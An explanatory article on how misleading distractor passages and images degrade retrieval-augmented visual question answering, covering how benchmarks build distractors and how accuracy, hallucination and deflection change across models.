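# Misleading distractor passages in retrieval-augmented visual question answering

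## What is a misleading distractor in retrieval-augmented visual question answering?

Visual question answering means answering a written question about an image. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text, can answer many such questions from the picture alone, like how many people are standing in it or what colour the car is. Other questions require a fact that the picture does not contain, such as the height of a dam or the diet of a snake. For these, developers often use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents from an index and adds them to the model's input before it answers.

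A distractor is a retrieved passage or image that seems relevant but lacks the answer or gives a false one. It is misleading when the model bases its answer on it. The model then gives a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have declined to answer, or even answered correctly.

### From photograph to answer

Suppose someone photographs a reservoir and asks, "How high is this dam?" The retriever first converts the photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar images get similar lists. *Ground Then Rank* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow. Each entry in the index is a Wikipedia article with one representative image, and the retriever returns the 20 articles whose image embeddings are closest to the photograph's. A reranker, a second scoring model that some systems leave out, then compares the sections of those articles with the question.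 The highest-scoring section goes into the prompt of the model that writes the answer.

Other systems also search with the words of the question, or put retrieved pictures into the prompt beside the passages. Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues (2025), in *Ask in Any Modality*, write the general scheme as follows. Encoders turn the query q into an embedding e_q and each document d_i into an embedding z_i in the same space. A function s scores how well the two match, and the system keeps the set

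X = {d_i : s(e_q, z_i) ≥ τ},

where τ is a threshold that can differ between text and images. The model G then produces the response r = G(q, X). In practice s mostly measures resemblance. Nothing in the formula checks whether a document contains the answer, and distractors enter through that gap.

Developers accept the risk because models store rare facts poorly. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points to knowledge that keeps changing and is "long-tailed", meaning that it concerns the many subjects that few texts mention. Retrieval helps a good deal with such knowledge. In *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 Mini answered questions about photographs taken mostly with smart glasses, and it got 37% right without retrieval and 49% with image and web search. *Breaking the Visual Shortcuts in Multimodal Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Lee, Jung and colleagues,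 2025) found that retrieval raised the answer scores of four vision-language models by roughly 20 to 25 points each. GPT-4o, for instance, went from 35.6 to 55.8 on one half of the test set.

### Why near misses are common

Pictures of different reservoirs can look alike. Ma and colleagues measured how often image search finds the article marked as correct in Encyclopedic-VQA, a benchmark with an index of two million Wikipedia articles. That article came first for 13.4% of questions and was in the top 20 for 48.8%, so for about half the questions, all 20 results were other articles. On InfoSeek, a similar benchmark with an index of 100,000 articles, the correct article came first for 45.6% of questions and was in the top 20 for 77.9%.

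Xu and colleagues attribute these misses to the difference between visual similarity and identity. Most retrievers use encoders in the style of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and these favour surface similarity. Photographs of one building can differ greatly depending on the angle or the decade, and different buildings can look nearly the same. In *WikiCLIP* (2026), a study of recognising entities in images, the most frequent error was predicting a related entity instead of the correct one. Gaps in the index explain far fewer misses. The image index that Wang and colleagues built covers 93% of the entities in their questions, but searching with the whole photograph found the right one only 52% of the time. Cropping the photograph by hand raised this to 58%.

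A retriever can also match the object correctly and still fetch the wrong page. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark around this case. One example pairs a picture of Scammonden Reservoir with a question about the cycling route that crosses its dam. The answer is in the article on the Pennine Cycleway, but a search by picture favours the article on the reservoir. They tested MuKA, a retriever that stores one picture per article. Its top result was more often a page about the pictured object that lacked the answer than the page that contained the answer.

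Reranking only partly closes the gap. Ma and colleagues found that a reranker trained on Encyclopedic-VQA put the right article first for 36.5% of that benchmark's questions.

### Kinds of unwanted evidence

In the invented question from earlier, suppose the photograph shows Aldmere Reservoir, whose grassy earth dam is 42 metres high. Gold evidence is the passage or image that contains the information needed for the answer. Here, it is the paragraph in the Aldmere article that gives the dam's height. Four other kinds of passage might appear alongside that paragraph or instead of it.

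A random passage, such as one on the history of the oboe, is not a distractor because it does not even seem relevant to the question, but researchers use such passages for comparison. *MUDDLE* (2026), a benchmark that uses whole multimodal documents as distractors, separates random noise from topical noise because earlier work had found that the harm depends on how the noise relates to the question.

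A hard negative is close in topic to the gold evidence, and a retriever is likely to return it. The article on Carrow Reservoir, a look-alike in the next valley with a concrete dam 58 metres high, is one. Every word of it is true, but it is about the wrong dam. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on text-only RAG, divides topical passages without the answer into three groups:

- Entity-relevant passages concern the right thing but omit the fact, like an article on fishing at Aldmere.
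- Relationship-relevant passages give the same sort of fact about other things, like a list of the heights of other dams.
- Theme-relevant passages offer background, like an explanation of how engineers build earth dams.

The look-alike page has no exact place in this scheme, because a text retriever never fetches a page for its picture.

A counterfactual passage contains a specific false answer, such as "The dam at Aldmere Reservoir is 67 metres high." This example names the right reservoir, so the question-answering model cannot reject it for being about another place. Researchers usually have a language model write counterfactual passages.

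A poisoned entry may contain the same sentence as a counterfactual passage, but an attacker has planted it in the index and designed it to fool both the retriever and the model. *RAGuard* (2026), a defence for text-only systems, trains on poisoned passages that a language model made by rewriting the gold document. Wording alone may therefore not distinguish a poisoned entry from a counterfactual passage.

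Terminology varies between papers. In *RbFT* (2025), which trains language models to withstand bad retrieval, hard negatives correspond to "noisy" documents and random passages to "irrelevant" ones. Images can also be distractors. For example, a retrieved photograph of Carrow Reservoir is a hard negative, and Wang and colleagues added images of this kind to their index.

### Test conditions and ideal behaviour

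Researchers study the effect of distractors by keeping the question fixed and changing the evidence. In *Benchmarking Deflection and Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Moratelli, Davis and colleagues (2026) define four conditions for their benchmark, VLM-DeflectionBench. The table applies these conditions to the Aldmere question.

| Condition | Retrieved evidence in the prompt | Example | Ideal behaviour |
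|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | None | Question and photograph only | Decline, unless the model has stored the fact |
| Oracle | Gold evidence only | Aldmere paragraph | Answer "42 metres" |
| Realistic | Gold evidence plus distractors | Aldmere paragraph and Carrow article | Answer "42 metres" |
| Adversarial | Distractors only | Carrow article | Decline |

A parametric answer comes from the model's stored knowledge and the query image, without retrieved documents. Moratelli and colleagues kept only questions for which four open-weight models all gave wrong parametric answers, so that answering correctly would depend on retrieval. The filter works less well on other models. GPT-5 still answered 23.7% of the questions correctly without retrieval, probably because its training data included some of them.

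Oracle and realistic inputs both contain the answer, but realistic inputs also contain distractors. The drop in accuracy from oracle to realistic inputs therefore measures the harm that distractors do. Errors on oracle inputs have some other cause, because those inputs contain only good evidence.

The word "adversarial" is a little unfortunate, since the condition needs no attacker. Ordinary retrieval produces it whenever the search misses every useful article. The ideal behaviour in this condition is also open to some dispute. A model might have memorised the height of the Aldmere dam and answer "42 metres" despite the Carrow article. Moratelli and colleagues would mark this answer as correct, but they want the model to refuse, because they instruct models to rely only on the evidence provided. That rule is sensible for a product whose users must be able to check the source, but less obviously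 so for a general assistant.

### Accuracy, hallucination and deflection

In the same benchmark, GPT-4o marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Accuracy is the share of correct responses, and hallucination is the share of incorrect ones. Deflection, which some papers call abstention, is the share in which the tested model declines to answer because the evidence does not support an answer. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o's marks on 92.6% of a sample of 400 responses.

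Many older benchmarks report only accuracy. These invented results, for two models on the same 100 questions in the realistic condition, show what accuracy leaves out.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40% | −10 |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | +30 |

Both models answer 40% of the questions correctly. Half of Model A's answers are false, while Model B gives a wrong answer one time in ten and abstains on the rest.

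Wang and colleagues combine these outcomes into a single score called truthfulness. A correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, and truthfulness is the average. In percentages, it equals accuracy minus the hallucination rate. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer rather than refuse only when p is above one half. If only accuracy counted, it should guess whenever it had some chance of being right.

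The two measures can rank real systems in opposite orders. A basic retrieval system built on Llama 3.2 11B had 35.3% accuracy and 43.9% hallucination on CRAG-MM, for a truthfulness of −8.6. The winning team in the competition based on that benchmark had lower accuracy, 29.3%, but only 9.6% hallucination, for a truthfulness of 19.7. (The winner's figures come from a private test set and the basic system's from the public one, so the comparison is approximate.)

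Truthfulness scores also have a limitation, because a model that refuses every question scores zero, which is higher than the basic Llama system's score. A model should deflect when it has only distractors, but not when it has the gold evidence.

"Hallucination" here covers wrong answers copied from the prompt as well as invented ones. A model that answers "58 metres" has probably copied the Carrow article, whereas "50 metres" appears nowhere in the prompt. Moratelli and colleagues acknowledge the distinction but count both as hallucination, for consistency across conditions. This makes the category less useful for studying distractors, because only the copied answer is evidence that the distractor caused the error.

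### The text-only origin

Research on distractors began with text-only language models. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) tested four small models on 10,000 real Google queries, giving them the gold passage together with high-ranked passages that lacked the answer. For example, if the question is about the colour of Napoleon's horse, the retriever might return a passage about the colour of Joséphine's. One such passage cut accuracy by up to 25% and several cut it by up to 67%, both in relative terms. Llama 2 7B scored 0.564 with the gold passage alone, 0.428 with one distractor added, and 0.180 with the gold passage in the middle of eighteen.

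Random passages did less damage and sometimes helped. With the gold passage next to the question, adding four random passages raised MPT 7B's accuracy from 0.215 to 0.293. But placing four random passages between the gold passage and the question lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy to 0.311.

Those models are now old. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, tested newer ones with up to 70 billion parameters, and they treated distraction as a matter of degree. They give a model one passage p that lacks the answer to a question q, and tell it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to do so:

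DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

Adding a passage that scored above 0.8 beside the gold passage lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81.1% to 75.2%, but lost only one point with a passage that scored below 0.2. Among passages written by a language model, those merely on a related topic distracted least, and those that tentatively suggested a wrong answer distracted most on average. If that pattern holds, the Carrow article, which gives a figure of 58 metres, should be more distracting than the article on fishing. Amiraz and colleagues also found that higher-ranked passages without the answer were more distracting, and that reranking made the top few even more so, which means that the distractors left after better search can be the most distracting ones.

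In text-only RAG, only another passage or the model's stored knowledge can contradict a distractor. Visual question answering adds the user's image as a source of evidence. The Carrow article describes a concrete dam and the user's photograph shows a grassy one, so a model that compared them would have grounds to reject the article even without the gold evidence. Retrieving pictures as well as text allows further conflicts, because a distractor passage may contradict a gold image. The photograph is less useful against the counterfactual passage, because it barely indicates whether the dam is 42 or 67 metres high.

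## How are misleading distractors built?

Researchers build misleading distractors in two ways. Some collect genuine documents that resemble the gold evidence but lack the answer, such as the article on Carrow Reservoir, which a search could return. Others take a true passage and make it false, for example by writing that Aldmere has a 67-metre dam. Collected documents resemble what a working retriever returns, but they may contain the answer in a part that nobody checked. Whoever writes a false passage knows which words are wrong, but a search might never return it.

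### Mining and filtering

Moratelli and colleagues collected most of the distractors in VLM-DeflectionBench by searching Wikipedia. They started with about 45,900 questions from six existing benchmarks, then used four open-weight "gating" models to decide which questions and passages to keep (Gemma3 27B, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, InternVL3 38B and VL-Rethinker 72B). In the conditions below, q is the question, v the image if there is one, and a the reference answer. G_j(...) is gating model j's response, and E is the mark GPT-4o gives it.

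1. Remove questions that models can answer unaided. A question stays only if all four models get it wrong without documents: E(q, G_j(q, v), a) = INCORRECT for every j.
2. Find distractors. EVA-CLIP, a large encoder of the CLIP type, compares the photograph with a Wikipedia index and returns the ten closest pages. The pipeline cuts these into passages of 250 tokens (words or parts of words), and Contriever, a text retrieval model, ranks the passages. All of them except the gold evidence K⁺ become candidates. For visual distractors, the encoder returns the ten most similar images that are not gold.
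3. Remove questions that nobody can answer. A question stays only if some gating model succeeds with the gold evidence: E(q, G_j(q, v, K⁺), a) = CORRECT for at least one j.
4. Test each distractor k on its own, and delete it if E(q, G_j(q, v, k), a) = CORRECT for at least one j.
5. Keep the question only if at least five distractors remain.

For the dam question, step 2 would probably retrieve Carrow Reservoir, because its photograph looks like the user's, and rank the paragraph with the 58-metre figure highly. Step 4 would keep that paragraph, because no model could get "42 metres" from it.

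More than 90% of the questions were removed. The remaining 2,775 samples average 1.9 pieces of gold evidence and 11.8 distractors each. They contain only 1,246 different questions because one question can apply to many photographs. InfoSeek supplies 1,646 of the samples and WebQA, a benchmark modelled on web search, supplies 826, together 89% of the total. MRAG-Bench, the only source whose evidence is purely visual, supplies 45.

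The procedure establishes that four particular models failed to get the answer from each distractor, but it does not guarantee that the passage lacks the answer. However, the filtering needs no human labels, and other researchers can repeat it with stronger models once the current questions become too easy.

Moratelli and colleagues reused the distractors already in WebQA and MMDocRAG. Dong, Chang and colleagues built MMDocRAG, described in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Generation for Document Question Answering*, from 222 long documents, which they split into paragraphs, tables and figures called quotes. For each of the 4,055 questions, they mixed the gold quotes with irrelevant ones from the 20 most similar to the question or the answer, making sets of 15 or 20.

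### Search, verification and matched length

Adding distractors makes the prompt longer, which can lower accuracy even if nothing in it misleads the model. A drop in accuracy therefore does not prove that the distractors' content caused it. *MUDDLE* separates the effects of length and content. It has 270 questions about 85 long PDF documents, and each distractor is a whole document of 10 to 40 pages.

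For questions about academic papers, the researchers searched Semantic Scholar for the paper's title and took the eight highest-ranked results. For manuals, financial reports and court filings, they searched the web for PDFs by keyword. They kept files with moderate text similarity to the source (cosine similarity between about 0.30 and 0.85), which excludes near copies and unrelated material.

To check for leaked answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to answer the question from each candidate's title and abstract alone. If it gave an answer, a second call compared that answer with the reference answer, and a match eliminated the candidate. A Claude model then rated the remaining candidates on whether they shared the source's subject, leaked the answer and were the right type of document. A word search looked for the answer in each distractor, and another automatic check rejected documents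 that shared too much vocabulary with the source. Finally, people reviewed the results by hand for faults such as leaks, duplicates and off-topic documents, and flagged 42 of 274 items for repair.

These checks have gaps because an abstract reveals little about a paper's later pages, and the word search skips short words and small bare numbers to avoid false alarms. An answer of "42" could pass both checks, leaving only the human reviewer to catch it.

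To separate the effect of topic from that of length, each question also has random documents, which are hard negatives taken from other questions. Both groups therefore come from the same searches and have the same page limits. For example, a camera manual might be a hard negative for a question about a rival camera and a random document for a question about a lawsuit. The source document appears alone, with two or four hard negatives, or with two or four random documents. If hard negatives hurt performance more than the same number of random documents, their topic is the likely reason.

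The prompt lengths match closely but not exactly. The median prompt with two hard negatives has 278,316 characters, 11% more than the median prompt with two random documents. With four distractors, the gap is about 6%. These gaps matter because the differences in accuracy are only a few points. The tests with distractors used text extracted from the PDFs because the page images would have exceeded the providers' input limits, so they provide no evidence about visual distractors.

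### Swapping one word

Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, avoided search altogether. Their benchmark, GIB-200K, has 200,000 questions about everyday photographs from COCO, a standard collection of images with captions and object labels. The questions are evenly split between objects, colours and spatial relations, and every answer comes from a fixed list. Suppose that a photograph shows a red bus and the question is "What color is the bus?" The method then works like this:

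1. Take a true caption that contains the answer, such as "A red bus stops beside a park", or fill in a template sentence.
2. Find the word that answers the question, "red".
3. Choose a near sibling from the list. For colours this is the one that looks most similar, here orange.
4. Substitute it, which gives "An orange bus stops beside a park."

False captions replace an object in the true caption with another from the same category, preferably one that often appears in the same COCO images. For spatial relations, the first choice is the opposite, so "on" becomes "under". A prompt can contain the true caption and up to 20 false copies of it, or a false caption alone.

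Swapping one word to make a true caption false leaves its length, style and topic almost unchanged, so if the model's answers change systematically, the swapped word must be the cause. A program can also mark the answers without a judge model, because the list of possible answers is fixed.

A model might still answer "orange" for some other reason, such as a general preference for that word, so Basavaraj and Chandel matched items in pairs. In the example's partner, the bus is orange and the caption calls it red. A model that follows the text answers "orange" and then "red", while one that follows the image answers "red" and then "orange". A model that answers "orange" both times has favoured that concept regardless of its source.

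Because this control relies on answers visible in the photograph, the results may not carry over to facts such as the height of a dam, where the image barely helps. The list also has only eleven colours, so a set of 20 false captions has to repeat some of them, and the test then also measures how a model responds to repeated claims. Finally, Basavaraj and Chandel acknowledge that the colour labels are noisy. A bus that one annotator called red may look orange to someone else, in which case a "false" caption calling it orange is arguably true.

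### Rewriting passages and altering images

Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026), in *Trust Before Fusion*, used a language model to rewrite whole passages. Their benchmark, QIMG-7, has 110 questions that call for answers of several sentences, such as a request for a short biography. Images appear only as retrieved evidence and not as part of the questions, so QIMG-7 tests multimodal RAG but not, strictly, visual question answering.

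The prompt for the rewriting model requires a passage that stays on topic and sounds plausible but gets at least two concrete facts wrong. It also forbids jokes and any hint that the passage is false. There are four kinds of false text:

- Unambiguous text changes a checkable fact. Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry moves to 1913.
- Conflicting text contradicts a key fact, for example by denying that the parties signed a treaty in 1992.
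- Misleading text relies on selective framing. A drug that helped some patients in an inconclusive trial becomes "broadly effective".
- Fabricated text adds plausible inventions, such as a report from a council that does not exist.

Each question has five rewritten passages, for a total of 550. A program chose the kind of falsehood before each rewrite, and the model returned the matching label every time. This is weak evidence that the passages fit their labels, because the model may have repeated the label from its instructions. The labels "unambiguous" and "conflicting" also overlap, since a changed date contradicts the original one.

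The seven kinds of image pollution range from a false caption to computed changes to the pixels. The table illustrates them with invented examples for Aldmere Reservoir.

| Image pollution | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Caption flip | The caption, but not the picture | A caption that places the reservoir in another country |
| Entity swap | The whole picture, which comes from another question | A portrait of a composer |
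| Semantic entity rewrite | The scene, through an image-editing model | The grassy dam turns into a concrete one |
| FigStep-style typography | A false claim appears as text on the picture | "Aldmere Dam, height 67 m" |
| Adversarial patch | A small computed pattern pushes CLIP's features towards a false concept | A patterned square that shifts the picture towards "bridge" |
| Image blend | Part of another picture merges with the original | A faint castle behind the water |
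| Neural style transfer | The texture and colours imitate another picture | The reservoir in the style of a desert photograph |

Each question appears with clean or false text, and with a clean image or one of the seven polluted ones. That makes 2 × 8 = 16 conditions per question, or 1,760 test cases. Because the question stays fixed, the effect of false text is a simple difference:

text effect = score(clean text, clean image) − score(false text, clean image).

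The effect of polluted images is the corresponding difference when the text is clean, averaged over the seven kinds. However, the comparison between text and images is uneven because each test case contains five passages but only one image, and the questions come from text-only datasets.

Two of the paper's authors checked 56 polluted images, eight of each kind. They judged 79% and 88% of them to be on topic, and 73% and 82% to contain a false fact. Each found 66% believable as evidence. They agreed fairly well, but they knew which kind of pollution each image had, and no outsiders took part. Because a fair number of the images contained no clear falsehood, a polluted image that does no harm doesn't necessarily show that the model resisted false information. The check did not cover the rewritten passages.

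### Choosing passages by measured harm

Amiraz and colleagues gathered many candidate passages for each question in text-only RAG and measured which one distracted a model most. Their distracting-effect score requires only the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE". Because the model does not have to write an answer, scoring many passages takes little compute.

Some candidates come from an ordinary search of Wikipedia, with or without a reranker. Others come from a search that steers away from the answer. It replaces the question's embedding E_Q(q) with

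E_Q(q) − λE_D(a),

where E_D(a) is the embedding of the answer. The subtraction favours passages that are close to the question but far from its answer. With λ = 2 the results drifted off topic, and with λ = 0.5 they were almost the same as in ordinary search, so Amiraz and colleagues used λ = 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also wrote candidates of four types: passages on a related topic, hypothetical scenarios with a different answer, wrong answers presented as misconceptions and wrong answers presented as possibilities.

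Before scoring, the researchers removed any passage that contained the reference answer word for word. They also used an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, to remove passages that implied the answer. They could then pick the highest-scoring passage for each question.

A distractor found this way can be true. For example, one question is when the anime series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the reference answer is April 2005. A retrieved passage reports that episodes with a new English dub began on the channel on September 29, 2007. All seven models tested gave this passage the maximum score of 1. Llama 3.2 3B answered with the 2007 date even when it also had the gold passage.

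The score partly measures how well a model follows instructions. Falcon 3 3B often ignored the instruction to abstain, so nearly every passage appeared to distract it. A model might also answer from memory, which would raise the score of a passage it had not used. Amiraz and colleagues reply that such effects are the same for all passages for a question, and that they use the score to rank passages within one question. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but a weaker defence of their cut-off for "hard" passages, because the cut-off is 0.8 for every question.

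### Difficulty tied to particular models

Filtering a benchmark with models is likely to leave the questions that are hardest for those models and closely related ones. Moratelli and colleagues tested the four filtering models on the finished benchmark. Without documents, the models answered 3.2% to 5.0% of the questions correctly, even though the filter had kept only questions that all four got wrong, probably because their answers vary a little between runs. The other ten open-weight models scored 2.5% to 4.9%, so the filter does not seem to have reduced the four models' accuracy more than the others'.

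The larger gap is between open-weight and proprietary models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 27.0% of the questions without documents, more than GPT-5. Moratelli and colleagues had stopped at four gating models because adding GPT-4o removed hardly any more questions, but newer systems would have removed more. Differences in accuracy between the two groups therefore reflect stored knowledge as well as skill at using evidence, most obviously when there are no documents.

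The filter may also distort the balance between wrong answers and refusals. As written, its first condition keeps only questions that all four models answer incorrectly, so it discards a question if any of them declines. This favours questions on which these models guess. On the finished benchmark, without documents, the four declined between 1.4% and 7.1% of the time, while six of the other ten open-weight models declined more than 19% of the time. Some of that difference may come from the filter rather than the models' general tendency to decline.

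Selecting passages by their distracting effect raises a similar problem, since a passage that misleads one model may not mislead another. In text-only tests, Amiraz and colleagues found strong rank correlations between models, so passages that distract one usually distract the rest. But the effect of an individual passage can still vary widely. One generated passage, which linked Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again" to the wrong film while describing the link as a misconception, scored 1.0 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers could compare models more fairly by choosing distractors with models they don't test.

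### Invented falsehoods and real search results

GIB-200K and QIMG-7 put false text directly into the prompt without testing whether a retriever would fetch it. An attacker would also have to get the text retrieved. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may differ from theirs, ranging from slight inaccuracies in trusted sources to obvious spam. Errors on the web also do not usually appear as five rewritten passages at once, or as 20 copies of one caption with a word changed.

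Artificial distractors are not necessarily harder than real ones. When Amiraz and colleagues compared their methods on Llama 3.1 8B, search with a reranker produced the most distracting passage for more questions than any other single method. But for about 48% of the questions, another method found or wrote a more distracting one. At least in text, a benchmark that uses only one source of distractors will therefore miss some of the most misleading passages.

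Rejecting the Carrow article takes a different skill from rejecting a false sentence about Aldmere, so success against hard negatives is only weak evidence that a model will resist counterfactual passages. Conversely, a model might detect a contradiction between two sentences about Aldmere and still confuse two similar dams.

### Distractors that contain the answer

A passage intended as a distractor may contain the answer. The published overall results for VLM-DeflectionBench show no sign that this is common, since every model was less accurate with distractors alone than with no documents. That comparison could still miss a small number of these passages, because models that try to rely on the evidence may also withhold facts they remember, which would lower their accuracy with distractors.

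The distractors in the 58 samples from MMDocRAG seem more likely to leak answers. Without documents, Keye-1.5 8B answered none of the questions correctly, but with only distractors it answered nine (15.5%). Ovis2 16B went from none to three. Claude Opus 4 showed no such rise, and with so few questions, some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses from numbers in the quotes. Leaks are still plausible because Dong and colleagues chose some of the irrelevant quotes for their similarity to the answer, and long reports often repeat a figure in a table and in the paragraph beside it. The later filter might have missed answers revealed only by two quotes together, since it tested each distractor separately.

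When the prompt contains only distractors, a model that finds a leaked answer in them appears worse at declining to answer than it is. When the prompt also contains the gold evidence, a leak gives the model a second place to find the answer, so the benchmark understates the harm that real distractors do.

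## How much accuracy is lost, and how much hallucination returns?

All 19 vision-language models in Moratelli and colleagues' results became less accurate when two distractors were added to the gold evidence. The losses ranged from 3 to 23 percentage points, with a median of 16. Hallucination rose for every model except Claude Opus 4, and the median rise was 12 points. There were roughly as many distractors as pieces of gold evidence, so about half of the evidence in these prompts was misleading.

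### Two distractors beside the gold evidence

The table gives results for six of the models. Each cell lists the percentages of questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, in that order.

| Model | Parametric (no documents) | Oracle (gold only) | Realistic (gold plus two distractors) | Adversarial (two distractors only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.7 / 74.8 / 1.5 | 73.1 / 12.6 / 14.3 | 59.5 / 25.5 / 15.0 | 4.1 / 34.7 / 61.2 |
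| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.0 / 65.5 / 7.5 | 59.8 / 13.9 / 26.3 | 51.0 / 20.5 / 28.5 | 1.7 / 22.2 / 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7 / 28.3 / 65.0 | 49.1 / 9.2 / 41.7 | 32.1 / 8.5 / 59.4 | 0.7 / 11.1 / 88.3 |
| Ovis2 16B | 4.0 / 70.8 / 25.2 | 64.4 / 31.4 / 4.2 | 61.1 / 35.2 / 3.7 | 3.9 / 71.9 / 24.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 2.5 / 26.6 / 70.9 | 42.6 / 10.3 / 47.1 | 23.5 / 14.9 / 61.6 | 0.6 / 15.6 / 83.8 |
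| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 3.2 / 92.3 / 4.5 | 61.0 / 33.9 / 5.1 | 45.2 / 49.5 / 5.3 | 2.4 / 83.9 / 13.7 |

Gold evidence cut GPT-5's hallucination rate from 74.8% to 12.6% and raised its accuracy from 23.7% to 73.1%. Adding two distractors raised the hallucination rate to 25.5%, reversing about a fifth of the earlier reduction, and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. GPT-5 declined to answer almost as often with the distractors as without them, so on balance nearly all of the correct answers it lost became wrong answers.

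The benchmark keeps only questions that four other models got wrong without documents, so 74.8% is not GPT-5's usual error rate, and the size of the improvement from gold evidence is also specific to this benchmark. The fall from 73.1% to 59.5% depends less on that initial error rate, since both figures come from prompts that contain the answer.

By contrast, adding distractors to the gold evidence barely changed Claude Opus 4's hallucination rate (9.2% without them, 8.5% with them), but its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 32.1% because it declined more often. Claude Sonnet 4 showed much the same pattern. This caution also limits accuracy when nothing in the prompt is misleading, since Claude Opus 4 declined 41.7% of the questions with gold evidence alone.

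Models sometimes refuse to answer even with gold evidence because they are unsure what the photograph shows. In one example, the photograph shows a snake, the question is what the reptile eats, and the gold passage describes the diet of the coral snake *M. tener*. Ovis2 16B and Claude Opus 4 recognised a coral snake and answered correctly. Mistral Small 3.1 declined because the passage did not establish that the snake in the picture was *M. tener*. A distractor about a similar animal would make that judgement even harder.

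The published accuracies of Claude Opus 4 and Mistral Small 3.1 with distractors may be too low. Weighting Moratelli and colleagues' results for each source dataset by the number of samples gives about 41% instead of 32.1% for Claude Opus 4, and about 34% instead of 23.5% for Mistral. Each model's accuracy loss would then be 8 or 9 points, around half the published figure. Mistral's published deflection rate of 61.6% with two distractors is also hard to reconcile with a later test in the same paper, where it was 52.0% with one distractor and 55.9% with ten. Claude Opus 4's hallucination rate is still 8.5% after the recalculation, so the contrast with GPT-5 remains.

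Which behaviour is preferable depends on how much a wrong answer costs. The truthfulness score deducts one point for a wrong answer. If it deducted w points instead, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 would tie in the realistic condition when

59.5 − 25.5w = 32.1 − 8.5w,

which gives w ≈ 1.6. With the higher accuracy for Claude Opus 4, they tie at about 1.1. GPT-5 is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer costs no more than a correct one gains, and Claude Opus 4 is better if a wrong answer costs twice as much.

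### Distractors without gold evidence

With only distractors in the prompt, GPT-5 answered 34.7% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer 61.2%. The open-weight models ranged from 15.6% wrong for Mistral Small 3.1 to 83.9% for Qwen2.5-VL 32B. Model size explains little of this variation. GLM-4.1V 9B Thinking hallucinated on 22.5% of the questions, about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while VL-Rethinker 72B hallucinated on 55.4%.

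With only distractors, 18 of the 19 models hallucinated less than they did with no documents. The exception was Ovis2 16B, whose rate rose by one point. Distractors still increase hallucination compared with gold evidence. They may reduce it compared with no documents because a model can detect that the answer is missing from the documents, whereas it tends to guess from a photograph alone. The benchmark's filter also exaggerates this difference because it favours questions on which models guess.

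Accuracy fell even where wrong answers became less common. GPT-5's dropped from 23.7% without documents to 4.1% with distractors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropped from 27.0% to 1.7%. The benchmark asks models to withhold remembered answers, and the totals don't separate those cases from ones where a model followed a distractor.

### From one distractor to twenty

Moratelli and colleagues also varied the number of distractors beside the gold evidence. Ovis2 16B had lost only 3 points with two distractors in the main test. Here, its accuracy fell from 59.8% with one distractor to 35.9% with ten, and its hallucination rate rose from 36.5% to 57.6%. Mistral Small 3.1's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 18.3%. It declined to answer only slightly more often, so its share of wrong answers rose from about 10% to 26%.

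Claude Opus 4 lost fewer points than Ovis2 16B, falling from 42.2% to 27.4% accuracy, while its hallucination rate stayed between 9% and 15%. But it also started with fewer correct answers. Relative to their accuracy with one distractor, Claude Opus 4 lost 35% and Ovis2 16B lost 40%. Claude Opus 4's main advantage was that fewer of its lost correct answers became false ones.

Some of the decline may come from prompt length, because ten distractors make the prompt much longer and this test had no random passages of the same length for comparison. Length is a less likely explanation in GIB-200K, where each distractor is only a one-sentence caption. Basavaraj and Chandel gave four open-weight models the photograph, the true caption and up to 20 false ones for 2,000 questions. The table shows the models' accuracy.

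| Model | True caption only | 1 false caption added | 5 added | 20 added | Decay rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 92.7% | 81.2% | 69.3% | 48.7% | −0.56 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 94.2% | 80.0% | 58.4% | 36.6% | −0.73 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 93.9% | 75.9% | 54.4% | 28.1% | −0.79 |
| LLaVA-Interleave 0.5B | 92.5% | 70.1% | 38.1% | 20.2% | −0.85 |

The decay rate summarises each row in one number. It uses odds, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, because accuracy cannot fall by the same number of points for ever. If p is the accuracy with k false captions, the rate is the slope b of the line that best fits

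ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·log₂(1 + k).

Since 1 + k is the total number of captions, b is the change in the log-odds each time that total doubles. For InternVL3, b is −0.56, so each doubling multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^−0.56, or about 0.57. With one caption, the model gave 12.7 correct answers for every wrong one. With 21 captions, after 4.4 doublings, it gave slightly fewer correct answers than wrong ones.

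The fitted line understates the harm of the first false caption. Adding it cut InternVL3's odds by about two thirds, from 12.7 to 4.3, while later doublings cut them by a little over a third on average. Until that caption is added, a model can answer correctly by copying the only caption it has, because no other caption disagrees with it.

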